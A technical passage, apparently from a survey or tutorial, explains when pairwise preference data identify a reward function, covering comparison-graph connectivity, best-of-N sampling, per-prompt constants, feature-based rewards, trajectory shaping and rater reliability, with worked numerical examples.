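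A simpler guarantee requires many more labels. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* bounds the probability that, in some compared pair, the same item is preferred every time. If no two of our 100 items differ by more than 1 point, this bound requires 39 labels on each of the 4,950 pairs to bring that probability below 5%. Bong and Rinaldo's condition holds with one label per pair, though it guarantees only the 20% limit.

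Their second theorem bounds the error when λ₂(J) is at least a constant times √(v log n), where v is the largest degree in the comparison graph. A finite estimate then exists with probability at least 1 − 1/n and, with high probability, the total error is at most a constant times κn/λ₂(J). The error scale resembles the square for small errors and the absolute value for large ones. The factor κ is at most the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) among the compared pairs.

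The difference in reward between two items therefore does not affect κ if nobody compared them. This helps when raters compare only items of similar quality. In simulations with 100 items, Bong and Rinaldo's bound tracked the growth of the error more closely than Shah and colleagues' bound, both when the rewards were more spread out and when raters compared only very similar items.

### How many random pairs connect the graph?

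A spanning tree connects 1,000 items with 999 pairs, but random pairs need about (n log n)/2, or 3,450. Most of the extra pairs are needed to reach the last few items. After 2,000 random pairs, about 18 items are still not in any pair. After 3,450, the expected number of unpaired items is about one, and the probability that the graph is connected is about 37%. After 5,000, that probability is about 96%.

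The threshold counts distinct pairs, and it concerns identification only. A finite estimate usually takes more labels.

Above the threshold, random graphs work well. Hendrickx and colleagues found in simulations that if each item has the same average number of opponents, the error levels off as the number of items grows. In our 100-item example, drawing all 4,950 pairs at random would give each item about 99 labels, give or take 10. The typical standard error would remain about 0.28. Random selection needs no calculation or earlier results, and raters can label all the pairs at the same time.

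### Choosing pairs to raise connectivity

Osting, Brune and Osher (2012), in *Optimal Data Collection For Informative Rankings Expose Well-Connected Graphs*, choose pairs to make λ₂ as large as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every large case quickly), so they add one pair at a time. They calculate the eigenvector for λ₂, which has one number for each item, and add the pair whose numbers differ most. In the two-group graph, these numbers are positive in one group and negative in the other, so the first pair they add has one item from each group.

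One test of the method used ratings of 2,367 films by users of Yahoo! Movies. Each difference between two ratings by the same user counted as a comparison, which gave 8.3 million comparisons and a λ₂ of 154. Adding 832 targeted pairs, or 0.01% of the total, raised λ₂ to 333, while adding the same number of random pairs made no noticeable difference. Most of the gain came from linking two weakly connected parts of the graph.

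The result describes only the graph. It does not show how accurate the film rewards would be, because nobody collected the 832 new comparisons. The calculation also treats all comparisons as independent and equally noisy. Independence is doubtful here, because a user who rated 1,220 films contributes more than 740,000 comparisons. For choices between two items, equal noise is a good approximation only when the items are closely matched. For each added pair, the method requires one eigenvector calculation and a rater who can judge both items. Like random selection, it does not depend on the raters' answers, so an analyst can plan the whole set in advance.

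### Active selection

Active methods use earlier answers to choose the next pair. Osting and colleagues describe one approach, which schedules the games expected to provide the most information. A label is more informative when the two items have similar rewards. Its weight is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3.

But a method that compared only items with similar rewards would create a graph like the path. Suppose we have 300 labels to measure A against D, whose rewards differ by 3. Comparing them directly gives a standard error of 0.27. Using 100 labels for each of A–B, B–C and C–D gives 0.39, because the errors add up along the chain.

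When two items differ by 10 points, comparing them through a chain of intermediate items works better than comparing them directly. With 1,000 direct comparisons, there is a 96% chance that the better item wins every time, in which case the difference has no finite estimate. If the same 1,000 labels are spread over a chain of ten 1-point steps, with 100 labels per step, the standard error is 0.71. A good active method for choosing comparisons therefore has to consider both the value of each label and the shape of the whole graph.

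Active selection requires waiting for answers before choosing more pairs, which is awkward when many raters work in parallel. The bounds of Shah and colleagues do not cover active selection because they assume pairs chosen in advance, and Bong and Rinaldo leave the theory of estimates from adaptively chosen pairs to future work.

### Best-of-N data

Many preference datasets for language models come from best-of-N sampling, which was not designed with the graph in mind. A model generates N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the dataset pairs it with either the worst response or a random one from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses how the choice of N affects the comparisons. It builds on an earlier result by Pukdee and colleagues that the number of labels needed depends on how well connected the comparisons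 are and on the margin, which is the reward difference between the two responses.

The theory is simplest for an idealised version in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. As N grows, the comparison graph then tends to a star around the best response. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N responses, the graph tends to a single edge between the best and the worst.

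Suppose the model generates A, B, C and D equally often, and the rejected response is a separate random draw:

| N | Share of labels that involve A | Share for B–C | A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 16.7% | 0.583 |
| 8 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 0.903 |
| 32 | 99.99% | 0.003% | 0.9999 |

A star was one of the best graphs in the earlier comparison, where the central item won about half the time. Here A wins almost every time, so we learn little from its comparisons with B and C about which of those two is better. In the best-against-worst version, 81% of the labels compare A with D when N is 8, and the share approaches 100% as N grows.

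A larger N also increases the margins of the reward function that training aims to recover, roughly in proportion to N, so an estimate can have a larger error and still rank two responses correctly. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful.

In the synthetic experiments, N = 2 matched or beat larger values once there were at least 8,192 labels. With 131,072 labels, its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points higher than that of N = 8. On prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, a larger N helped when labels were few, and a small N was never more accurate. For example, 2,048 labels with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 labels with N = 2. The judge was another reward model, so the experiment does not show how human raters' mistakes would affect the trade-off.

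Using fewer labels means generating more responses and doing more work for each label. The 2,048 sets of 16 contain 32,768 responses, twice as many as 8,192 pairs. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best response in a set takes about log₂ N pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament takes N − 1 comparisons, or 15 for N = 16, so 2,048 labels would require 30,720 judgements. Raters can avoid most of this work if they can pick the best of 16 images at a glance, but not if they have to read 16 long answers.

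If raters run a knockout tournament among 16 responses, the dataset should keep all 15 matches, because they form a spanning tree that connects every response. The usual procedure stores only one pair, which leaves the other 14 responses out of the graph.

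## What is recovered when the reward is a model over prompts, responses or trajectories?

In a typical preference dataset for language models, raters compare two responses to the same prompt, never responses to different prompts. If an item is a prompt together with one response, 10,000 prompts give 20,000 items, and the comparison graph has 10,000 components of two items each. If each item had its own reward, unrelated to the others, 9,999 differences between components would remain unknown. The data would also contain no information about a third response to any prompt.

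Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, which ranks whole language models. The arena data they describe covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average, whereas a response in a reward-modelling dataset typically takes part in only one. A reward model therefore has to rely on assumptions about how the rewards of different responses are related.

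### A constant for each prompt

Suppose raters compare responses only within prompts, and these comparisons connect all the responses to each prompt. The data then determine the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x up to a constant c(x), which can differ for every prompt.

These constants make no difference to RLHF. For a given prompt, the ideal policy gives response y a probability proportional to

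π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ),

where π₀ is the starting model and τ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from it. Adding c(x) multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response, and the factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. If the network cannot reach the ideal policy on every prompt, the earlier argument about adding 100 to every reward still applies, because all candidate models face the same mix of prompts.

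The constants do matter when rewards are compared across prompts. Let A and B be responses to one prompt, and C and D responses to another. The rewards 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 fit the comparisons of A with B and C with D equally well. An engineer keeping the best two of the four responses as training examples would choose A and B under the first reward function, but A and C under the second. The same problem arises in a search for the prompts on which a model performs worst. Comparing two language models by their average reward is safe if both answer the same prompts, because the constants cancel, but not if they answer different ones.

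A result of Pukdee and colleagues shows how the constants can disappear. If the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt come from independent draws, the choice probabilities always fit the Bradley–Terry model with the reward

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)),

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of drawing y as the preferred and as the rejected response. Suppose we draw the rejected response uniformly and the preferred one with probability proportional to exp(r), using the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0. For the first prompt, the formula returns log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 for A and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.62 for B. For the second prompt, it returns the same two numbers for C and D. The differences within each prompt are correct, but A's lead of 2 over C has gone.

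### Features in place of a connected graph

A parametric model reduces the number of unknowns by making many items share the same parameters. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of d features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) lists the features of the prompt and response and w lists their weights. The log-odds of choosing y over y′ are then

w · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)).

Knowing the choice probability for a pair gives one linear equation for the d weights w. These equations determine the weights if and only if the feature differences of the compared pairs span the d-dimensional space. If they don't span it, some nonzero vector v is perpendicular to every feature difference, and adding v to w leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. Conversely, the difference between any two sets of weights that fit all the probabilities is perpendicular to every feature difference,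 so it must be zero when the feature differences span the space.

The connected-graph condition is the special case in which each item has its own feature, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. The feature differences then span every direction except a common shift of all the rewards if and only if the comparison graph is connected.

With shared features, the comparison graph no longer has to be connected. Identifying a reward with 4,096 weights requires at least 4,096 pairs with linearly independent feature differences, and each pair can come from a different prompt. Sun and colleagues point out that the weights can then be fitted by ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, an approach that dates to 1973, and used to predict the rewards of new responses.

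The model also compensates for having only one label per pair. That label shows which response was chosen, but not how probable that choice was. Kaufmann and colleagues note that standard RLHF therefore relies entirely on the model generalizing between comparisons to learn how strong a preference is. In effect, the model treats pairs with similar feature differences as repetitions of the same comparison.

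Using shared features does not identify the constant for each prompt. A feature of the prompt alone, such as whether it asks for medical advice, has the same value for both responses, so it cancels in the comparison and the data cannot determine its weight. Leaving such features out produces a unique set of weights and makes the rewards look comparable across prompts. But w · φ(x, y) + c(x) fits the data equally well for any constants c(x), so no comparison within a prompt could show that leaving those features out was a mistake.

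### An example with matched lengths

Suppose the reward depends on two features, accuracy (1 if the response is accurate, 0 if not) and length in hundreds of words. The true weights are 2 and −0.5, so raters like accuracy and dislike length. An engineer worries that length will distract the raters and shows them only pairs of equally long responses.

Every length difference in the data is zero, so the weight on length can take any value:

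| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Accurate over inaccurate, equal length | Accurate, 100 words, over inaccurate, 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |

All three rows fit the raters' choices perfectly. In the bottom row, a long inaccurate response has a higher reward than a short accurate one, and a language model trained on this reward would learn to write long responses. A penalty on large weights would select the middle row, but, as before, the penalty would determine that choice, not the raters' preferences.

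Adding pairs of equally accurate responses that differ in length identifies the weight on length. When the lengths differ by 100 words, raters choose the longer response with probability 0.378. The log-odds of that choice are −0.5, which is the weight on length per 100 words.

The weights on length and accuracy cannot be identified separately if the two features always vary together. Suppose every accurate response is 200 words longer than its inaccurate alternative, so every feature difference is (1, 2), and raters choose the accurate response with probability 0.731. These choices establish only that the weight on accuracy plus twice the weight on length equals 1. Weights of 2 and −0.5 fit, but so do weights of 0 and 0.5, which give reward for length and none for accuracy.

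If the feature differences barely span the space, the weights are identified but estimated imprecisely. With 1,000 pairs of equally accurate responses whose lengths differ by 10 words, the standard error of the weight on length is about 0.63, which is larger than the weight. If the lengths differ by 200 words, the standard error is about 0.04.

The rank condition also assumes that some set of weights fits the raters' choices exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that if none does, training on unlimited data minimizes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) between the true and predicted choice probabilities. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data, so the learned weights depend on which pairs the raters compared. For example, suppose the reward rises by 1 for every 100 words up to 300 words and then falls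 at the same rate. The learned weight on length, per 100 words, is 1 if the pairs contain only responses under 300 words, −1 if they contain only responses over 300 words, and 0 if the data is an even mixture of these two kinds of pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this result by altering some simulated choice probabilities so that no reward function could reproduce them, without changing the best-fitting reward function. With 131,072 labels, the fitted rewards were close to that best fit, with a typical error of 0.07. The predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 when the Bradley–Terry model was correct.

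### When groups of raters label separate domains

Companies may ask doctors to judge medical answers and programmers to judge code. This leaves the comparison graph disconnected, even if all the raters share one reward function. A parametric model can combine the two groups' labels if the same weights apply in both domains.

Suppose the doctors see pairs that differ only in accuracy, and the programmers see equally accurate pairs that differ only in length. The doctors' choices determine the weight on accuracy, and the programmers' choices determine the weight on length. Only the pooled data span both features, so the model fitted to them can predict the doctors' choice between a short accurate answer and a long inaccurate one.

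That prediction depends on the assumption that length matters as much in medicine as in code. If each domain has its own two weights, the same data determine only two of the four, leaving the weight on length in medicine and the weight on accuracy in code undetermined. Since each group works in only one domain, the data also cannot separate a difference between the domains from a difference between the groups.

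Even if both groups labelled pairs that varied in both features, the level of one domain relative to the other would still be unknown, because a feature that marks an item as code has the same value for both items in every pair. Giving some raters work in both domains would not fix this under a shared reward function if each comparison stayed within one domain. A rater has to compare a medical answer with a program, or the analyst has to assume how the two levels are related.

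### The connectivity degree

For a neural network, the set of weights that fit the data is harder to describe, and many different weights can produce the same rewards. Pukdee and colleagues therefore compare reward functions instead of weights. They ask how different two functions could be on the test data if they nearly agreed on the training data. Let f and g be two reward functions that the model can represent, and let h = f − g. The connectivity degree, λ_conn, is the smallest possible value, over all such f and g, of

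(average of (h(x, y) − h(x, y′))² over the training pairs) ÷ (average variance of h(x, y) within each test prompt).

The value is zero if two functions agree on every training pair but disagree about the reward differences between test responses. The denominator uses the variance within each prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt does not affect it, and the measure concerns only comparisons within prompts.

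Suppose there is one prompt, each response has its own reward, and the test responses are uniformly distributed. Then λ_conn is the number of responses times the algebraic connectivity of the comparison graph, with each edge weighted by its share of the labels. For our four items, λ_conn is 0.78 when the labels are divided equally among A–B, B–C and C–D, and 0 if B–C is left out. It is 2.67 when the labels are divided equally among all six pairs. For a linear reward, λ_conn is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the feature differences in the training pairs with the variation of the features in the test responses. It is positive when the feature differences span the feature space.

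In the length example, suppose the lengths of test responses have a standard deviation of 200 words, but the two responses in each training pair differ by only 10 words. For two reward functions whose weights on length differ by 1 per 100 words, the numerator is 0.1² = 0.01 and the denominator is 2² = 4, so λ_conn is at most 0.0025.

The average squared error of the fitted reward differences on test pairs is at most a constant times 1/λ_conn times a term that grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with the number of labels. This holds if rewards are bounded, the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the reward model can represent the true reward function. It also gives a bound on accuracy, because two responses are ranked correctly whenever the error in their reward difference is smaller than the true difference. For any threshold k, the share of pairs ranked correctly is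 therefore at least the share with a true difference of k or more, minus the share with an error of k or more. The share with an error of k or more is at most the average squared error divided by k². Both the margin and the connectivity therefore matter, as we saw with best-of-N data.

#### Synthetic experiments

Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory with 16 items that served as both prompts and responses. A two-layer neural network defined the true rewards, and another with the same architecture learned them from simulated choices. In one experiment, they varied the rejected responses from mostly bad to mostly good. Connectivity was highest when the rejected responses were drawn nearly uniformly, about 120 times lower when they were mostly bad, and about 660 times lower when they were mostly good.

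Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. One would expect this from a worst-case measure. A low value means the data cannot distinguish some pair of reward functions, but the true function may not belong to such a pair.

Choosing the distribution of rejected responses to maximize connectivity raised it in every setting, but accuracy improved only when the margins were large. When the true rewards were very close together, the choices contained too little information for better connectivity to help.

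#### Four real datasets

To test on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on embeddings (lists of numerical features) from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10,000 preference pairs from each of four datasets: HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasize safety; UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions; and SHP. They tested every model on the same UltraFeedback pairs, with new labels from another reward model. The margins are the reward differences that the trained models learned.

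| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, gave the lowest accuracy. SHP gave higher accuracy than both despite its smaller margins. But UltraFeedback gave higher accuracy than SHP with lower connectivity, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to its larger margins. PKU-SafeRLHF also gave higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite lower connectivity and smaller margins, although that gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

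UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of prompts. The table therefore has only three independent cases of transfer to a new dataset. Its accuracy scores measure agreement with a reward model, not with people.

The absolute values of connectivity are hard to interpret. In the version for a general set of test pairs, connectivity is 1 if the training and test pairs have the same distribution, yet UltraFeedback scores only 0.0009 on its own test set. Estimating thousands of feature directions from a limited sample may explain part of the gap. At most, the values seem useful for comparing candidate datasets.

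### Comparing responses to different prompts

Comparisons between prompts can determine the constants that comparisons within prompts leave undetermined. If each of 10,000 prompts has two connected responses, 9,999 well-chosen comparisons between prompts would connect the whole graph. If the comparisons were chosen at random, it would take about 46,000, by the formula for random graphs in the previous section.

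Sun and colleagues found that comparing responses to different prompts can improve a reward model even when it is used only to choose among responses to the same prompt. They generated two responses to each prompt with six language models, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. They simulated the raters with an existing reward model, adding random errors that were more common when two rewards were close. The simulated raters compared either two responses to the same prompt or two prompt–response pairs drawn at random from the dataset. Sun and colleagues trained new reward models on 40,000 of these labels, used them to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, and scored the chosen responses with the original reward model.

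Training on cross-prompt comparisons gave better results. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and varied which two they used:

- With the two middle-ranked responses, which were similar in quality, training on same-prompt comparisons often produced a reward model that was of little use, and cross-prompt comparisons helped substantially.
- With the best and worst responses, cross-prompt comparisons made much less difference, though they did no evident harm.

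Randomly chosen responses to the same prompt were about as close in reward as the middle-ranked ones, so ordinary datasets probably have the same problem.

The comparison graph alone can't explain this improvement. If each response appears in only one comparison, 20,000 responses form 10,000 components whether or not the comparisons cross prompts. A better explanation is that comparisons between dissimilar responses contain more information about the weights. For a feature with weight 1, a label on a pair whose feature values differ by z has information p(1 − p) × z² about that weight, where p is the choice probability:

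| Difference z | Information per label |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.17 |

Comparing very similar responses provides almost no information about the weight, because even a large change in the weight would hardly affect the choice. The label is also less informative when the responses are very different, because the outcome is nearly certain. This reconciles the experiments with a theoretical result in the same paper that supports comparing responses with fairly close rewards to keep the errors under control.

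The experiments do not show whether people could make these comparisons well, because the simulated rater scored responses to all prompts on a single scale. A person choosing between a good poem and a mediocre but useful program may not have such a scale, and two people may use different ones. Their labels would still connect the graph, but the constants would reflect whatever standard the raters used to compare unlike tasks.

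### Which step rewards fit the same trajectory comparisons?

In robotics and games, raters often compare trajectories, and the reward function assigns a reward to each step. The usual model assumes that raters judge a trajectory by its return, the sum of its step rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Even if comparisons determine the differences between returns, different step rewards can produce the same returns.

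Suppose an agent starts in state S and reaches an exit through either room X or room Y, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to X | 0 | 9 |
| X to exit | 10 | 0 |
| S to Y | 5 | 5 |
| Y to exit | 2 | 2 |
| Return through X | 9 | 9 |
| Return through Y | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Under both reward functions, a rater chooses the route through X with probability 0.900, so no number of comparisons between complete routes could show whether the reward comes from entering X or leaving it.

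This is an example of potential shaping, which changes the reward of each step from state s to state s′ according to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here a is the action, and Φ assigns each state a number called its potential, which is zero for the exit. In the example, Φ is 10 for X and zero elsewhere. Entering a state adds its discounted potential to the return, and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount. The starting state's potential is subtracted but never added, so the return of a complete trajectory changes by −Φ(start).

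If all possible starting states have the same potential, potential shaping changes every return by the same amount, so comparisons cannot reveal it. Skalse and colleagues prove that for comparisons of complete trajectories with logistic noise of a known strength, the only other undetectable changes are to the rewards of steps the agent can never reach. Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, so it is harmless when the goal is to find an optimal policy. Changes to the rewards of unreachable steps are a problem only if the reward function is later used in an environment where the agent can reach them.

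Starting potentials must be equal because some comparisons are between trajectories with different starting states. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proves that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the preference between two distributions over trajectories if and only if they have the same distribution of starting states. If raters compare only trajectories with the same starting state, each starting state can therefore have its own potential. This is the same ambiguity as the constant for each prompt, with the prompt as the starting state and the response as the rest of the trajectory.

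Comparing fragments removes much of the ambiguity. If raters in our example compared only the last steps, they would choose X over Y with probability 0.9997 under the original reward and 0.119 under the alternative. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of all possible fragments, again with known logistic noise, determine the reward of every step except impossible ones. These comparisons even rule out adding the same constant to every step's reward, because they include comparisons between a single step and an empty fragment, whose return is zero.

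Real raters usually compare video clips of equal length, and they don't compare a clip with nothing. This case lies between comparing complete trajectories and comparing arbitrary fragments. Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of limits on fragment length to future work.

When clips have equal length and there is no discounting, adding a constant to every step reward changes both returns equally. Knox and colleagues show in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that adding a constant can reverse the goal of a task. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a destination. Arriving in 5 steps gives a return of −5, and wandering for 20 steps gives −20. If we add 2 to every step reward, the returns become 5 and 20, and the best policy is to avoid the destination for as long as possible. Preferences between two-step clips have the same probabilities under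 both reward functions.

The shift is harmless if every trajectory from a given state has the same length. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force all tasks to have a fixed length. In their experiments with variable-length tasks, reward learning from summed rewards performed very poorly without a correction for the shift.

### Do people judge summed reward or regret?

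Knox and colleagues also question whether people judge clips by summed reward. In the same task, two clips might both start 5 steps from the destination, with the agent walking two steps towards it in the first and two steps away in the second. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that raters will choose each half the time, but most people would probably prefer the first.

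Their alternative is that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour. Let V*(s) be the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) the best expected return after taking action a there. The regret of a clip is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over its steps, and the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

σ(regret of clip 2 − regret of clip 1).

Walking towards the destination has a regret of 0. Walking away has a regret of 4, because the agent ends up 7 steps from the destination instead of 3. The model therefore predicts that raters will choose the first clip with probability 0.982.

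Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all clips of a given length identify the set of optimal policies if raters judge by regret. Any reward function that fits the data must rank the clips by regret in the same order as the true reward function. Optimal clips have zero regret and all others have more, so the clips at the top of the ranking are the optimal ones. The actions in these clips are the optimal ones in each state, which determines the optimal policies. The argument uses only the order of the clips, so it works with or without noise.

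For summed reward, they give counterexamples. One is the constant shift. Another is a choice between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. If raters judge outcomes without noise, they rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11 points. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10. A third uses single-step clips, which contain no information about the discount factor.

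These results are compatible with those of Skalse and colleagues, who assume a known discount factor and data that include fragments of every length. The noise also matters, because logistic choices would reveal the size of the prize in the gamble. The regret proof also establishes less, since it guarantees only the right optimal policies and not the step rewards.

If raters judge by regret but the engineer fits a model that sums rewards, the fitted reward for each step is its negative regret, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). In a deterministic task without discounting, this equals R(s, a, s′) + V*(s′) − V*(s), which is the original reward shaped with V* as the potential. It has the same optimal policies as the original reward. However, comparing clips of equal length does not determine a constant added to every step's reward, and a poor choice of that constant can make the agent avoid the destination.

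Knox and colleagues compared the two models on preferences they collected from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who judged clips of a delivery vehicle moving around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the reward functions learned with it led to better policies.

The grid was deterministic, and good routes were probably easy to recognize. The regret model assumes that raters can tell optimal from suboptimal behaviour, which is less plausible for tasks they do not understand well. It also assumes that they prefer a sensible decision with an unlucky outcome to a foolish one with a lucky outcome. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. If some raters judge outcomes and others judge decisions,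 their choice probabilities can differ even though they have the same reward for every step, and pooling their labels would then be a mistake.

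## What if raters share a reward but differ in reliability?

Some people judge more accurately than others. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed an experiment where 25 participants chose which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference in every trial. Xing fitted a logistic curve to each participant's choices and found slopes between 0.45 and 2.70, a sixfold range.

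The model with one shared reward and a reliability β(s) for each rater s allows for such differences. The log-odds that rater s chooses i over j are

β(s) × (r(i) − r(j)).

*Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) derives this formula from errors of perception. A rater senses the reward of each item with some random error and picks the item that seems better. The typical size of the error is proportional to 1/β(s). The reliability can also be negative, for a rater who tends to pick the worse item out of malice or because they misread an instruction.

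### Changes that leave every choice probability the same

Three changes to the rewards and reliabilities have no effect on the log-odds:

- adding the same constant to all rewards;
- multiplying all rewards by a positive number and dividing all reliabilities by it;
- reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability.

We could identify the scale of the rewards in the earlier sections only because we assumed that every rater had a reliability of 1. Without that assumption, we can learn at most the ratios between reward differences, for example that one difference is twice another. This matters little in RLHF, because doubling the rewards has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and engineers tune that penalty anyway.

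Sign reversal matters more because it inverts the ranking. It can't happen if all reliabilities are positive. If some may be negative, the analyst needs outside information to rule it out, such as knowing that one particular rater is trustworthy. Jin and colleagues start their algorithm with every reliability at 1 and acknowledge that this assumes most raters are trustworthy.

### A connected comparison graph no longer suffices

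Suppose a careful rater with a reliability of 1 compares X with Z, and X's reward is 1 higher than Z's. A hasty rater with a reliability of 0.25 compares Y with Z, and Y's reward is 2 higher than Z's. The log-odds are 1 for X over Z and 0.5 for Y over Z, so the raters choose X with probability 0.731 and Y with probability 0.622. An analyst who assumed equal reliability would conclude that X's lead over Z is twice Y's, when it is half, and would rank X above Y, although Y has the higher reward. The comparison graph is connected, but more labels of this kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking.

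The same problem affects the running example, in which raters 1, 2 and 3 judge only A–B, C–D and B–C, each with log-odds of 1. All of these combinations fit perfectly:

| Reliabilities of raters 1, 2, 3 | Rewards of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 0.2, 1, 1 | 7, 2, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0.25, 2 | 5.5, 4.5, 4, 0 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 0 |

If all reliabilities are positive, the order A, B, C, D is still certain, as it was with an unknown link function. But the data contain no information about the relative sizes of the three gaps. Each rater judged one pair, so a gap of any size fits the data if we adjust that rater's reliability.

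### How many cells are enough?

Each cell (one rater and one pair) gives one equation. With M raters and K items, there are M + K unknowns: one reliability per rater and one reward per item. Fixing the reward's shift and scale by convention leaves M + K − 2 unknowns, so identification requires at least M + K − 2 cells.

For a single rater, this minimum is K − 1, the number of edges in a spanning tree. Each additional rater adds one unknown, their reliability, which takes one cell to estimate. A new rater therefore provides information about the sizes of reward differences only from their second cell on. A thousand raters who judge one pair each could identify the rewards if they were all equally reliable, but not if each had an unknown reliability. With the feature-based rewards of the previous section, d feature weights replace the K − 1 free rewards, so the minimum becomes M + d − 1.

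The running example has three cells but needs at least 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. Even five cells are not always enough, because some equations may follow from the others. We can check for this with the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how each cell's log-odds respond to small changes in the unknowns. In the row for rater s and the pair i, j, the entry for β(s) is r(i) − r(j), the entry for r(i) is β(s), the entry for r(j) is −β(s), and all other entries are zero.

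Suppose rater 3 also compares A with B and C with D. At the true values, the Jacobian is:

| Cell | β(1) | β(2) | β(3) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, A–B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater 2, C–D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rater 3, B–C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Rater 3, A–B (added) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rater 3, C–D (added) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

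No row of the matrix is a combination of the others, so its rank is 5, the highest possible value. The rewards and reliabilities are therefore locally identified, meaning that the only nearby values that also fit the data differ from them by a shift or a change of scale.

The two added cells work because rater 3 now judges a chain that connects all four items. This rater's log-odds are 1 for each step, so the three gaps must be equal, whatever the rater's reliability. Rater 1 and rater 3 have the same log-odds for A over B, so they must be equally reliable. The same reasoning applies to rater 2 and C over D.

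Having raters 1 and 2 both judge B against C would also work. But if rater 1 judged B–C and A–C instead, there would still be five cells, but the rank would be only 4. Rater 1's log-odds for A–C must equal the sum of those for A–B and B–C, so the third comparison only checks the model. Rater 2's judgement of C and D would not be linked to anyone else's scale.

For this model, the local test settles the global question too. Write t(s) for 1/β(s). Each equation then becomes

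r(i) − r(j) = t(s) × (the log-odds in the cell),

which is linear in the unknown rewards and the unknown t(s). Linear equations cannot have several isolated solutions, so if the rank is M + K − 2, the only remaining ambiguities are the shift, the scale and, when negative reliabilities are possible, the sign. The argument requires each rater to have a nonzero reliability and to have judged at least one pair of unequal items.

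An analyst can run the test before collecting any labels. The rank at randomly chosen values is almost certainly the highest possible for the design. If that rank is below M + K − 2, no amount of labelling in those cells will identify the rewards.

The most common danger in practice is probably a dataset with two blocks judged by different raters. If the blocks share a single item, the comparison graph is connected and the shift is common to both blocks, but the scale is not, so reward gaps in one block cannot be compared with those in the other. A reliable rater who judges pairs of items with unequal rewards in both blocks would fix this.

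### Raters who guess do not connect anything

If rater 3 had a reliability of zero and guessed every time, the comparison graph would still have an edge between B and C, but it would carry no information. The analyst would see a probability of 0.5, which a careful rater would also produce if B and C were equally good.

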